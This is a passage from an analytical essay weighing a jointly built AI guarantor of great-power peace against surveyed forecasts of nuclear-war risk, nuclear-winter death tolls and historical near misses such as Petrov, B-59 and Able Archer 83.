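Neither side would accept an enforcer that the other had built alone. The two could train a new system together, with each watching the data and the training. Each could also let the other examine its existing systems, including their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. They could then hold the new system's weights jointly, for example behind two locks that open only together, so that neither could alter the guarantor on its own. They could also test copies of the system in a thousand simulated crises, a check that human institutions can't offer because nobody can copy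 a judge's mind.

These checks have serious weaknesses. Reading a model's weights does not by itself reveal what the model will do, and one side might sabotage the joint training without the other noticing. Both sides would also need to verify their checking tools.

Supporters reply that the guarantor only has to be better than the alternative. If B expects 35 from the settlement, 30 from war and nothing from a sabotaged guarantor, it should sign as long as it thinks the chance of sabotage is below about 14%.

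For a country with a second-strike capability, though, the alternative to a guarantor is usually another year of armed peace. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.25%, and a leader regards nuclear war and a sabotaged guarantor as equally bad. A leader planning for the next 20 years should refuse a guarantor with a 10% chance of a hidden flaw, because the risk of war over that period is about 5%. Few leaders plan for a century, over which the risk of war is 22% and the same guarantor would look like the safer choice.

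Trust might grow in other ways. If armies and economies come to depend on AI, leaders will already rely on it for their survival and may trust its advice to accept a settlement. States could also begin with a narrow agreement, such as joint control of one class of weapon, and extend it if it worked.

Advanced AI could make the underlying problem worse before a guarantor exists. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's theory to a conflict between people and AI systems. He expects them to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, and to distrust each other's promises, because those capabilities may grow in sudden jumps. Two states whose armies depended on AI would face similar problems. This strengthens the case for a guarantor but also makes the states more likely to fight before they have one.

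The terms of a settlement would also reflect who held power when the parties signed it. If the AI systems served individual leaders, a few people might divide the world among themselves and make the arrangement permanent. The main objections to a superintelligent guarantor are that people could misuse it, that it could have the wrong goals, and that war could break out during the race to build it.

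### Whether the guarantor must be superintelligent

Fearon and Powell show why an enforcer would help, but not that lasting peace is impossible without one. In their models, peace also holds if power shifts slowly, if attacking first brings little advantage, or if war is ruinous enough. Arms control can help with the first two conditions, and nuclear weapons already make war that ruinous. France and Germany, which have no common sovereign, have also stopped preparing for war with each other.

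If peace needs an enforcer, that enforcer may not have to be superintelligent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman base their argument on roughly human-level AI and say that superintelligence does not seem important to it. If the great powers voluntarily handed over their nuclear weapons, the guarantor's power would come from controlling them. It would have to be trustworthy, hard to sabotage and able to run an inspection service and an army. A very large number of reliable human-level systems might manage that.

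A guarantor that had to overcome resistance would probably need superintelligence, because it would have to find hidden submarines and disable missiles before their crews could launch them. Nobody has shown that even a superintelligence could do this.

The guarantor would also have to keep up with the states it watched. If one of them secretly built a superintelligence, a human-level guarantor might lose control. A world that had decided never to build superintelligence would need to prevent such secret projects anyway, and could also give the guarantor that job.

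A world without superintelligence could still try to build a guarantor from human-level AI, if the great powers agreed. That would require AI well beyond the narrow tools of the arms-control proposals, and many of the same worries about trust would apply. The world would lose the chance to impose peace on a great power that refused, and to design a settlement too difficult for people and human-level systems to work out. How much that chance is worth depends largely on whether the United States, China and Russia would ever consent to an enforcer.

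## How large the yearly risk is, and how much a war would destroy

The value of a guarantor of peace also depends on how likely nuclear war is without one and how many people such a war would kill. A nuclear war within 500 years is almost certain at Hellman's best guess of 1% a year, but the chance is 22% at the superforecasters' figure of about 0.05% a year. Nobody can measure the risk directly, so most of the evidence comes from asking people who study nuclear weapons or who have a good record of predicting other things.

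### What people have forecast

Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist who studies expert prediction, ran the earliest of the main surveys. In 1988 he asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1997 he repeated the exercise and added a question about nuclear war. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the answers after 25 years in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

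In 2005 the American senator Richard Lugar asked 79 experts about the chance of a nuclear attack. In 2015 a think tank called the Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21) polled 50 security experts about a nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters traded arguments and then revised their forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts, which asked about nuclear catastrophe.

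Luisa Rodriguez (2019), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, reports two further sets of forecasts. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom collected one from experts in 2008. The other came in 2018 from Good Judgment Inc., which pays superforecasters to make predictions.

These people forecast very different events, so the table groups their forecasts by severity. The last column converts each forecast into a constant yearly risk.

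| Event | Year and who answered | Forecast | Yearly equivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any use in combat | 1997, 11 proliferation experts | 29% within 50 years | 0.7% |
| Any use in combat | 1997, 23 others | 30% within 50 years | 0.7% |
| Any nuclear attack | 2005, 79 experts | 20% within 10 years | 2.2% |
| Attack by a state that kills anyone | 2018, superforecasters | 1% before 2021 | 0.4% |
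| One weapon kills over 1,000 people | 2022, 4 nuclear experts | 4.5% by end of 2030 | 0.6% |
| One weapon kills over 1,000 people | 2022, 37 superforecasters | 4% by end of 2030 | 0.5% |
| At least 1 million deaths | 2008, experts | About 30% by 2100 | 0.4% |
| Over 10 million deaths | 2024, 110 nuclear experts | 5% by 2045 | 0.25% |
| Over 10 million deaths | 2024, 41 superforecasters | 1% by 2045 | 0.05% |
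| Over 80 million deaths | 2015, 50 security experts | 5% within 20 years | 0.26% |
| Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2022, 13 nuclear experts | 8% by 2100 | 0.11% |
| Over a tenth of humanity dies | 2022, 88 superforecasters | 4% by 2100 | 0.05% |
| At least 1 billion deaths | 2008, experts | About 10% by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2022, 13 nuclear experts | 0.55% by 2100 | 0.007% |
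| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 survivors | 2022, 88 superforecasters | 0.074% by 2100 | 0.001% |
| Extinction | 2008, experts | 1% by 2100 | 0.011% |

Much of the disagreement about the risk of "nuclear war" arises because the estimates are for different events. Most estimates for any use of nuclear weapons are between 0.4% and 0.7% a year, and most of those for at least 10 million deaths are between 0.05% and 0.26%. Hellman's 1% is for full-scale war, so it is high even compared with the estimates of other worried experts.

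In 2024, superforecasters gave a war that kills 10 million people about the same yearly probability that they had given in 2022 to one that kills 800 million. These estimates are hard to reconcile unless nearly every war that killed 10 million people would go on to cause a worldwide famine, which few of the forecasters seem to believe. The mismatch probably arose because different people answered different questions in different years, and because small probabilities are hard to tell apart.

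Other writers quote the 2015 figure as 6.8%, which PS21 gave in its announcement, once for the next 20 years and once for the next 25. Rodriguez concluded that the full report had mixed up its columns of means and medians. In her corrected version, the mean is 8.53% and the median is 5%, and 6.8% is halfway between them. Williams and colleagues use the median in their text, but in their table of earlier surveys they use 6.8% and treat the forecast as ending in 2030. Together, these choices give a yearly equivalent of 0.45%, compared with 0.26% for the median over 20 years.

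They also call Tetlock's 29% a median, but it is a mean, and the difference matters in a group of eleven. His respondents had to choose from 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. The experts' average for the first ten years was 5%, which is what you would get if five or six of them answered 10% and the rest answered zero. This scale can't distinguish a yearly risk of 0.1% from no risk at all.

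Rodriguez averaged several of these forecasts to get two widely quoted estimates, 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. The first uses 2.2% from the Lugar survey, 0.39% from the 2008 survey, 0.4% from Good Judgment, and 1.4% from counting the bombings of 1945 as one nuclear war in 74 years. She doubts that last figure because nobody could retaliate in 1945. The second uses 0.24% from PS21, 0.01% from Good Judgment, and 0.9% from a model of accidental war by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler.

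An average of such different numbers mostly reflects the largest one. The accidental-war model accounts for nearly four fifths of the 0.38%. A reader suggested the geometric mean instead, which treats an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low as equally wrong. That would reduce the first figure to about 0.8% and the second to about 0.13%. Rodriguez warns that both of her averages are "deceptively precise".

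The 2022 tournament asked about three dates, so its results also show whether forecasters expected the risk to fall. Superforecasters put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity at 0.5% by 2030, 1.83% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. This implies a yearly risk of about 0.06% up to 2030 and 0.045% in the second half of the century. For nuclear experts, the yearly risk started twice as high, at 0.12%, and fell to 0.10%. Both groups expected the risk to fall by only a quarter or a fifth over roughly fifty years. In the most optimistic case for deterrence, it halves every fifty years, which is about twice as fast.

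### The 2024 survey

Williams and colleagues worked with the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, which works to prevent nuclear conflict. To qualify as experts, participants needed five years' experience of nuclear weapons policy, or two years and a relevant graduate degree. The median participant spent nine hours on the two questionnaires and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation, far more effort than most polls involve.

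The main question was how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within some five-year period before 2045. The median estimate was 5% for experts, 1% for superforecasters and 10% for 401 members of the public.

The experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their estimates ran from 1% to 18.5%, or from about 0.05% to 1% a year. So a quarter of the experts gave estimates no higher than the typical superforecaster's, and another quarter gave estimates about as high as Hellman's or higher. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ran from 0.15% to 2.3% for the whole period.

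People who forecast a high risk cited wars and tensions between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons, new military technology and the decay of arms control. Those who forecast a low risk pointed to the record since 1945, better safety mechanisms and leaders' wish to survive. Some also argued that only a large exchange aimed at cities could kill 10 million people.

Great powers account for only part of this risk. Participants were asked which conflict would be the cause if a catastrophe happened, and they gave Russia and NATO an average of 26%, according to the online summary of *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*. Experts typically gave China and the United States 10% to 15%, India and Pakistan 15%, and the Korean peninsula at least 20%. War between great powers thus accounts for perhaps 40% of the risk, or about 0.1% a year based on the experts' median estimate. A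 lasting settlement among the United States, Russia and China would leave the rest of the risk in place unless it also restrained smaller nuclear states.

Participants also estimated how likely various events were before 2030 and how each would change their forecast of a catastrophe by 2045. In the table, "×3" means the forecast would triple.

| Event before 2030 | Chance: experts | Effect: experts | Chance: superforecasters | Effect: superforecasters |
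| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deliberate nuclear attack | 1% | ×4 | 0.5% | ×6.7 |
| Nuclear launch after a false belief of being under attack | 1.3% | ×3 | 0.1% | ×3 |
| Accidental nuclear explosion | 1% | ×1 | 0.05% | ×1 |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills 500 | 5% | ×3.1 | 1.8% | ×2.8 |
| Fighting between Russia and another NATO state kills 500 | 10% | ×3 | 5.5% | ×1.9 |
| China invades Taiwan | 25% | ×2.3 | 19% | ×1.9 |
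| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills 500 | 20% | ×1.4 | 6.5% | ×1 |
| A terrorist or other non-state group gets a nuclear weapon | 1% | ×2 | 0.3% | ×1.8 |
| Iran gets nuclear weapons | 25% | ×1.5 | 30% | ×1.2 |

Taiwan stands out because experts thought an invasion both fairly likely and very dangerous. If the overall risk is 5%, an invasion would raise it to 11.5%. The risk without an invasion must then be about 2.8% for the weighted average to be 5%. Ruling out an invasion before 2030 might therefore reduce the risk nearly as much as all the arms-control measures in the survey. The calculation is rough because only 36 experts answered the question and their forecasts reflect what an invasion would reveal about the world as well as what it would cause.

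Some events that arms controllers care about made no difference to the median forecast, including summits between rivals, an American promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and ballistic missile submarines becoming easier to find. The submarine result is surprising, because deterrence theory depends on forces that an enemy can't destroy. Perhaps participants doubted that submarines could become vulnerable enough by 2030 to matter. About half of the experts thought an accidental explosion would raise the risk, but roughly 15% of participants thought it would lower the risk by frightening governments into action.

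### What six policies might achieve

In the second questionnaire, Williams and colleagues asked about six policies that would apply to several nuclear states or to the United States alone. They told participants to count only each policy's effects, and to ignore what its adoption would reveal about relations between governments.

| Policy | Cut in risk: experts | Cut in risk: superforecasters | Chance of adoption: experts | Chance of adoption: superforecasters |
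| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A secure crisis network linking the leaders of all nuclear states | 25% | 15% | 15% | 10% |
| Every nuclear state reviews its own systems for ways to launch by mistake | 20% | 10% | 15% | 7% |
| Five nuclear powers assess AI in nuclear command and suspend high-risk uses | 20% | 7% | 20% | 9% |
| The American president can no longer order a nuclear attack alone | 10% | 3% | 10% | 4% |
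| All nuclear states ratify the ban on nuclear tests | 10% | 5% | 6.5% | 5% |
| Seven nuclear states sign a treaty to stop making bomb material | 9% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| All six together | 50% | 42% | – | – |

The experts estimated that all six policies together would cut the risk by 50%. Their separate estimates would multiply to a cut of about 65% if the policies worked independently, so they evidently thought that some of the policies would prevent the same wars. About one participant in twelve expected that ending the president's sole authority would increase the risk, because it might slow the American response or make American threats less believable.

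If the yearly risk is 0.25%, keeping the 500-year risk to 10% would require a twelvefold cut, so halving the yearly risk falls far short. But if the yearly risk starts at 0.05%, as the superforecasters estimate, the six policies would cut the 500-year risk from 22% to about 13.5%, which is close to the 10% target. Whether ordinary arms control is enough may therefore depend more on the starting risk than on how much arms control can achieve.

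The policies can reduce the risk only if governments adopt them. When each policy's estimated effect is weighted by its chance of adoption, the expected cut in risk is about 12% using the experts' estimates and about 3% using the superforecasters'. The experts thought a $500 million campaign could raise the chance that governments adopt the crisis network from 15% to 25%, and the safety reviews from 15% to 30%.

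Twenty-five experts also thought a successor to New START would cut the risk by 20% and had a 20% chance of coming about. Ten experts on China and the United States thought regular high-level nuclear talks between the two countries would cut the risk by 25% and had a 45% chance of starting.

Williams and colleagues recruited few people from Russia, China or the Koreas, offered the questionnaires only in English, and drew mostly on universities and think tanks. They concede that their list of policies favours restraint over building up forces, although some experts think a build-up would do more to prevent war. The most experienced experts were also the most sceptical that the listed policies would help.

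### How far to trust the numbers

No one can check a probability of nuclear war the way a weather forecaster can check a 10% chance of rain, by seeing whether it rains on about one such day in ten. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions that resolved within one to six months, about matters such as elections and epidemics. Their skill may carry over to a rare event decades away, but nobody has shown that it does.

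Lugar's experts gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and none came. This is only weak evidence against their forecast, since a correct forecast of 20% would be followed by no attack four times out of five. Even if their yearly risk of 2.2% had applied ever since, the world would have had a 63% chance of avoiding a nuclear attack over the 21 years to 2026. The absence of an attack in those years favours a yearly risk of 0.05% over one of 2.2%, but by less than two to one.

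Tetlock's scores for forecasts made in 1997 illustrate the same difficulty. Proliferation experts had put the chance of nuclear war at 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while non-experts said 13% and 18%. No war came, so the experts scored better, but an answer of zero would have scored better still. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that the non-experts would have outscored the experts if a war had broken out before 2007.

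The same experts did predict better than the non-experts which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead. This is some reason to listen to specialists about the causes of nuclear risk, such as the spread of weapons, though this skill may not extend to estimating the chance of war itself.

Their longer forecasts look less reliable. The experts' averages rose from 11% over 25 years to 29% over 50 and 40% over 100. These imply a yearly risk of about 0.5% until 2022, 0.9% from then until 2047, and 0.3% after that. It is hard to see why anyone in 1997 would have expected the middle period to be the most dangerous. The respondents probably had a rough sense of danger and picked numbers that seemed suitable for each period.

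Beliefs about deterrence also shaped the answers. In 1997, people who considered deterrence fragile gave much higher chances of war at every time horizon. Experts in 2024 showed the same pattern, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. To the extent that people's forecasts follow from their theories of deterrence, a survey can't show which theory is right.

*Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Kwong, Bartoux and Acton, 2025) describes three workshops that the Carnegie Endowment held in 2024, in which informed people disagreed widely about how likely a crisis was to escalate. The 36 participants were forecasters, nuclear specialists and experts on particular countries. Each workshop considered four imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Every crisis began with 25 deaths, and participants estimated the chance of each step in its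 escalation: 100 more deaths, an alert of the rival's nuclear forces, nuclear use in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear strike on an American state.

For one of the Chinese crises, participants' estimates of the chance of all-out nuclear war differed by a factor of 10^20. If the crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimate would imply a wait of 11 seconds for such a war, and another's a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

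Part of the spread comes from multiplying probabilities. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance gets an overall probability of 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold disagreement at each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. Hellman's chain of probabilities has the same weakness, though with fewer steps.

The average depends more on how much weight the high estimates deserve than on how widely the estimates spread. If one expert says 9% and another says practically zero, someone who trusts them equally should say about 4.5%, however close to zero the second estimate is. The workshops offer little help in choosing those weights, because Kwong and colleagues found no connection between a person's field and how dangerous they thought the crises were. Participants were also oddly confident about how a war would escalate.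 On average they gave a single path a 70% to 75% chance of being the one that led to all-out war, yet they named between five and eight different paths for each crisis.

Governments still act on such numbers. Kwong and colleagues cite the journalist Bob Woodward's account that in autumn 2022 American intelligence estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. The troops withdrew before they were encircled, so nobody can know whether the estimate was good.

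The experts' 5% chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 may be too high. People who find nuclear war alarming may be more likely to make a career of studying it. The experts' answers to narrower questions also point to a lower figure. They put the chance of a deliberate attack before 2030 at 1% and of a mistaken launch at 1.3%, or together about 0.4% a year. At that rate, the chance of either by 2045 would be about 8%. They put the chance of a catastrophe after such an event at 15% to 20%. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4%, much nearer to the superforecasters' 1%. Medians of separate questions don't necessarily combine this way, and some experts may expect the danger to grow after 2030, but the mismatch suggests that the 5% is less reliable than the hours spent on it imply.

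Williams and colleagues also asked participants to guess what the median expert would say, since people who do this well sometimes forecast real events better. The third of experts who did it worst had a median forecast of 25%, compared with 2% for the third who did it best. But anyone with an extreme view will do badly on this test, whether or not the view is right, because people tend to assume that others agree with them. When the experts guessed each other's answers about events before 2030, those who did best tended to give higher forecasts of catastrophe.

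Superforecasters may be making the opposite mistake. They tend to start from how often something has happened before, which for nuclear catastrophe is never, and 81 years is too short to reveal a risk of 0.25% a year. It seems reasonable to treat yearly risks of 0.05% and 0.25% as serious possibilities and 1% as a less likely one. If the first two are equally likely and the true rate stays constant, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe is 14% over a century and 47% over 500 years.

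### How many people a war would kill

A nuclear war would kill people at once through blast, heat and radiation, and might kill far more later through hunger. The risk of hunger depends on soot from burning cities. Sunlight would heat the soot until it rose into the stratosphere, where rain could not wash it out. It could stay there for more than a decade, making the ground below colder, darker and drier. Aguirre credits the prospect of this nuclear winter with helping to bring about the arms cuts of the late cold war.

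The best-known estimates of the famine come from Lili Xia and colleagues (Nature Food, 2022), who assumed that international food trade would stop. In their smallest war, India and Pakistan explode 100 weapons, each as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, over each other's cities, releasing 5 million tonnes of soot. About 27 million people die directly, and some 255 million more have no food by the end of the second year. In the largest war, the United States, Russia and their allies use 4,400 weapons, releasing 150 million tonnes of soot. About 360 million people die directly, and more than 5 billion could starve.

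Hunger therefore accounts for over 90% of the deaths in both cases, and the totals depend heavily on the size of the war. The large scenario uses more warheads than the 3,566 that the United States and Russia have deployed today, but fewer than their usable stockpiles contain. It also assumes the warheads hit places that burn well. An attack on missile silos in open country would produce much less soot than the same number of explosions over cities.

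Scientists disagree about whether even burning cities would produce so much soot. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that little of the soot would reach the stratosphere, so the climate would hardly change. Climate scientist Alan Robock, who has studied nuclear winter for decades, and his colleagues replied that the team had modelled an area with too little to burn. Researchers at Livermore, another weapons laboratory, later found that the answer depends largely on how much fuel a city contains. The US National Academies reviewed the evidence at Congress's request in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). They found large uncertainties at every stage from explosions to fires, smoke, climate and food, and did not settle the dispute.

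Participants in the 2022 tournament had the same argument. Some thought that a war between India and Pakistan could starve a large part of the world, while others doubted that even a global war would cause a nuclear winter. One team observed that most nuclear winter researchers had campaigned for arms control, but could not tell whether their politics had influenced their models or the other way around.

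Soot from a nuclear war would heat the stratosphere and damage the ozone layer. In *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used earlier simulations of wars that produce 5 million and 150 million tonnes of soot. In the most recent of these simulations, the smaller war destroys about 40% of the world's ozone, nearly twice as much as previous studies had found. Xu and colleagues estimate that the extra ultraviolet light would cause up to 75,000 additional skin cancer deaths over the following century.

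The larger war would slightly reduce deaths from skin cancer, because its soot would at first block much of the sunlight. Several years later, with the soot thinning and up to three quarters of the ozone gone, the ultraviolet index in the tropics would pass 35. The World Health Organization calls anything above 11 extreme. Even so, skin cancer would kill far fewer people than hunger. Ultraviolet damage to crops and animals could matter more, but Xu and colleagues did not estimate it. They also assumed the amounts of soot, so their results are not evidence of how much a war would produce.

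### Why extinction is much less likely than war

Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion survivors. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament pointed out that a war between great powers would probably hit the northern hemisphere hardest, and that some people live in places nobody would attack, such as remote Pacific islands. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have about a 7% chance of ending in extinction or near-extinction according to the nuclear experts' figures, and about a 2% chance according to the superforecasters'. The two groups' estimates of the chance of the disaster itself differed only by a factor of two, so the Forecasting Research Institute suspects they disagreed more about nuclear winter than about war.

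The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that nuclear war has about a 1 in 1,000 (0.1%) chance of causing an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Other estimates, some of them for extinction alone, run from 0.005% to about 1.6% over roughly the same period, or from about a twentieth of his figure to 16 times it.

A yearly risk of 0.25% gives a 22% chance of nuclear catastrophe within a century, about 220 times Ord's 0.1% estimate of the existential risk from nuclear war. At 0.05% a year the chance is 5%, about 50 times his estimate. At these rates, Ord's estimate implies that between 98% and 99.5% of such catastrophes would leave humanity able to recover. If his estimate applied to every century, the existential risk would be about 0.5% over 500 years and 1% over a thousand.

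On Ord's figures, a 1% risk of existential catastrophe is as much as nuclear war poses over a thousand years. Someone who cares mainly about the survival of civilisation should therefore reject a guarantor of peace with even a 1% chance of causing one, unless it also removed other dangers. Ord also thinks that great-power war threatens humanity less directly, for instance by driving states to develop other dangerous weapons, and a guarantor that prevented such wars would reduce that threat too.

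The case for a guarantor looks stronger when measured in expected deaths. The nuclear experts estimated a 0.11% chance each year that nuclear weapons will kill a tenth of humanity, which implies an average of almost 900,000 deaths a year. The superforecasters' figures imply a little over 400,000. For comparison, road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year.

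## What the near misses show

Near misses are far more common than nuclear wars, so forecasters can try to use them to estimate the yearly risk of war. They would multiply the number of near misses per year by the average chance that one ends in war. The number is fairly easy to estimate, but the chance is much harder, partly because some of the most famous accounts depend on one or two witnesses.

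### October 1962, away from the capitals

Kennedy and Khrushchev acted cautiously during the Cuban missile crisis, but they could not supervise everyone handling their weapons. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) describes several incidents that neither leader knew about at the time. On 25 October a bear triggered an intruder alarm in Duluth, Minnesota, which should have set off similar alarms at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the signal to launch aircraft sounded instead, and planes with nuclear weapons were heading for the runway before anyone noticed the mistake.

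Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile was about to hit Florida. They had been running a test tape of an attack when a satellite appeared on their screens. The unit that should have told them about the satellite had other duties because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not running. The operators learned of their error only when the predicted impact time passed without an explosion.

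The Soviet submarine B-59 may have come closer to using a nuclear weapon. On about 27 October the US Navy dropped practice depth charges to force it to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The crew had been unable to contact Moscow for two days and did not know whether war had begun. In the best-known version, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his men to ready the torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to let him fire it.

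Later research has weakened this version. The submarine's communications officer said in an interview that Arkhipov had helped calm the captain, but that they were never close to firing deliberately. Sources also conflict on whether the crew could have fired without an order from Moscow. Arkhipov's own account, from a 1997 conference, puts the dangerous moment after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low and fired close to it. If the captain had taken this for an attack, he might have dived and fought back. The witnesses agree that the crew was isolated and frightened, but not on how close they came to using the torpedo.

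Another story from the same week is even less certain. John Bordne, who served in an American missile crew on Okinawa, says his unit received an order to launch 32 nuclear missiles and did not fire them because the order did not match the alert level. Others dispute his account, and the order may never have existed.

### False alarms on the warning screens

The evidence is much better for the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980, which left official records and led to investigations. On 9 November 1979 a technician at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, loaded a training tape into a live computer, and screens showed a massive Soviet attack. Missile crews went on high alert and bombers prepared to take off. The satellites and radars showed no attack, and officers called off the alert after six minutes. A State Department official wrote in a now declassified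 memo that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

NORAD then built a separate test site, but it did not prevent the next fault. In June 1980 a single bad computer chip caused several more alarms. Bomber crews again got ready, and the other warning systems again showed no attack. According to a later memoir, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to tell him that missiles were coming. It is unclear whether that call came in 1979 or 1980.

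On 26 September 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds caused a Soviet satellite to give a false warning of an American missile launch. Relations were terrible because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to decide whether the alarm was real before radar could have confirmed or ruled out a launch, and he decided it was false. Baum and colleagues write that he declined to report it to his superiors, while other accounts say he reported a malfunction.

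Most of what we know about that night comes from interviews Petrov gave after the Soviet Union collapsed. Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, doubts that a different report from Petrov would have led to a launch, because Soviet leaders would have wanted more than a satellite signal. If he is right, Petrov was one of several safeguards against a launch.

In 1995 a false alarm apparently reached a head of state. On 25 January Russian radar detected a scientific rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It flew like a submarine missile meant to explode high in the atmosphere and blind Russian radars before a larger attack. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but nobody had told the radar crew. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had activated the suitcase used to authorise a nuclear launch. Russian satellites detected no other missiles, and the alarm ended.

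In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), Barrett, Baum and Hostetler know of only one false alarm that led an American or Russian leader to consider immediate retaliation, the Norwegian rocket launch of 1995. But the main evidence for Yeltsin's part in it is his own statement, made during a disastrous war in Chechnya, when he had reasons to want to look vigilant. Some specialists think he exaggerated.

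### An exercise that looked like preparation for war

In November 1983 NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Soviet leaders were already worried about an American first strike, and their intelligence services watched the exercise for signs of a real attack. Soviet forces moved some leaders to a bunker and put nuclear bombers on runway alert. The danger passed when the exercise ended on schedule.

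Archival evidence is mixed on how much Soviet leaders feared an attack during Able Archer. A secret American review from 1990, released in 2015, took the Soviet fear seriously. It concluded that the American officers who chose not to answer the Soviet alert with one of their own had acted on instinct, without knowing how dangerous the situation might be. Papers the State Department published in 2021 include one officer's account of Soviet air units preparing for immediate nuclear use. But the historian Simon Miles, who worked in the archives of the Soviet Union's former allies, argued in 2020 that Soviet leaders never believed an attack was imminent. Both accounts could be right, because commanders can order precautions against an attack they do not expect.

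### A stray missile and a short war in South Asia

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile that came down about 120 kilometres inside Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did not retaliate. India took two days to admit the launch publicly, although the two countries have a military hotline. It later dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure. Both governments agree on these facts, but India never accepted Pakistan's demand for a joint inquiry, so outsiders know little about what went wrong.

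The launch came at a quiet time, but during the fighting of May 2025 the same missile could easily have looked like a deliberate attack. On 10 May India struck an air base near the headquarters that manages Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that controls those weapons, and the defence minister then denied that any meeting had taken place or was planned. The two sides agreed to a ceasefire the same day.

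Donald Trump claimed to have prevented a nuclear war, while Indian officials said the fighting had stayed entirely conventional. There is no good public evidence that India or Pakistan prepared its nuclear weapons for use. The danger was that a conventional strike might have hit something important to Pakistan's nuclear forces, or that Pakistan might have thought a strike was intended to do so.

### Luck or safeguards

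*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report from the think tank Chatham House, concludes from 13 cases that the world has been lucky. It argues that individuals prevented disaster several times, often by breaking the rules. So far these people have erred on the side of caution, but nobody can be sure that the next officer will, or that officers in every nuclear state would.

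Benoît Pelopidas, a co-author, later led a European research project on the subject. According to CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, the project studied incidents in which factors outside anyone's control, including technical failures and breaches of protocol, averted a catastrophe. Pelopidas counts an officer's breach of protocol as luck because a government cannot take credit for a good outcome that its own procedures would have prevented. In *The unbearable lightness of luck*, he warns that overconfidence in the control of nuclear weapons is itself a danger.

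Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, explained in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) why such failures might keep happening. In a complicated system, small faults combine in ways nobody planned for, as the satellite and the test tape did in 1962. Extra safeguards add new parts that can fail. In 1968 an American bomber crashed in Greenland near the early-warning radar it had been watching. It was there to prevent false alarms by letting the air force know whether the Soviets had destroyed the radar. If one of its hydrogen bombs had exploded, the air force could easily have mistaken the blast for a Soviet attack.

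Bruno Tertrais draws the opposite conclusion in *"On The Brink"—Really?* (2017), arguing that no incident since the Second World War has come close to nuclear war. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, makes an exception for the Cuban missile crisis but suggests there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since. Luisa Rodriguez of Rethink Priorities noticed that many of the false alarms ended when officers found no other sign of an attack and called off the alert. This could mean that the checks work, though she considers it very weak evidence.

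Both sides can even cite the same accident as evidence. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode. Accounts differ on whether three of its four safeguards failed or five of six, but they agree that a last switch held. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that the country had escaped an explosion "by the slightest margin of chance". An optimist would answer that engineers fit several safeguards because they expect some to fail. But if one cause can disable five of them, the sixth is probably less reliable than its design suggests.

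The safeguards explanation fits 1979 and 1980 well. Officers followed their procedures and checked one source of information against a second, which was right. The explanation fits B-59 badly because the crew could not check whether war had begun.

But these checks weaken in a crisis. Barrett and colleagues cite the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radars and intelligence about Soviet intentions. Any two of the three were enough for a confident warning of attack. In a severe crisis, intelligence might already point to war, so a single faulty sensor could be enough to complete the warning. NORAD also considered treating the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack. The 1979 alarm, which came on a quiet November morning, is therefore much less reassuring about a crisis like that of October 1962 than about quiet times.

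### From near misses to a yearly risk

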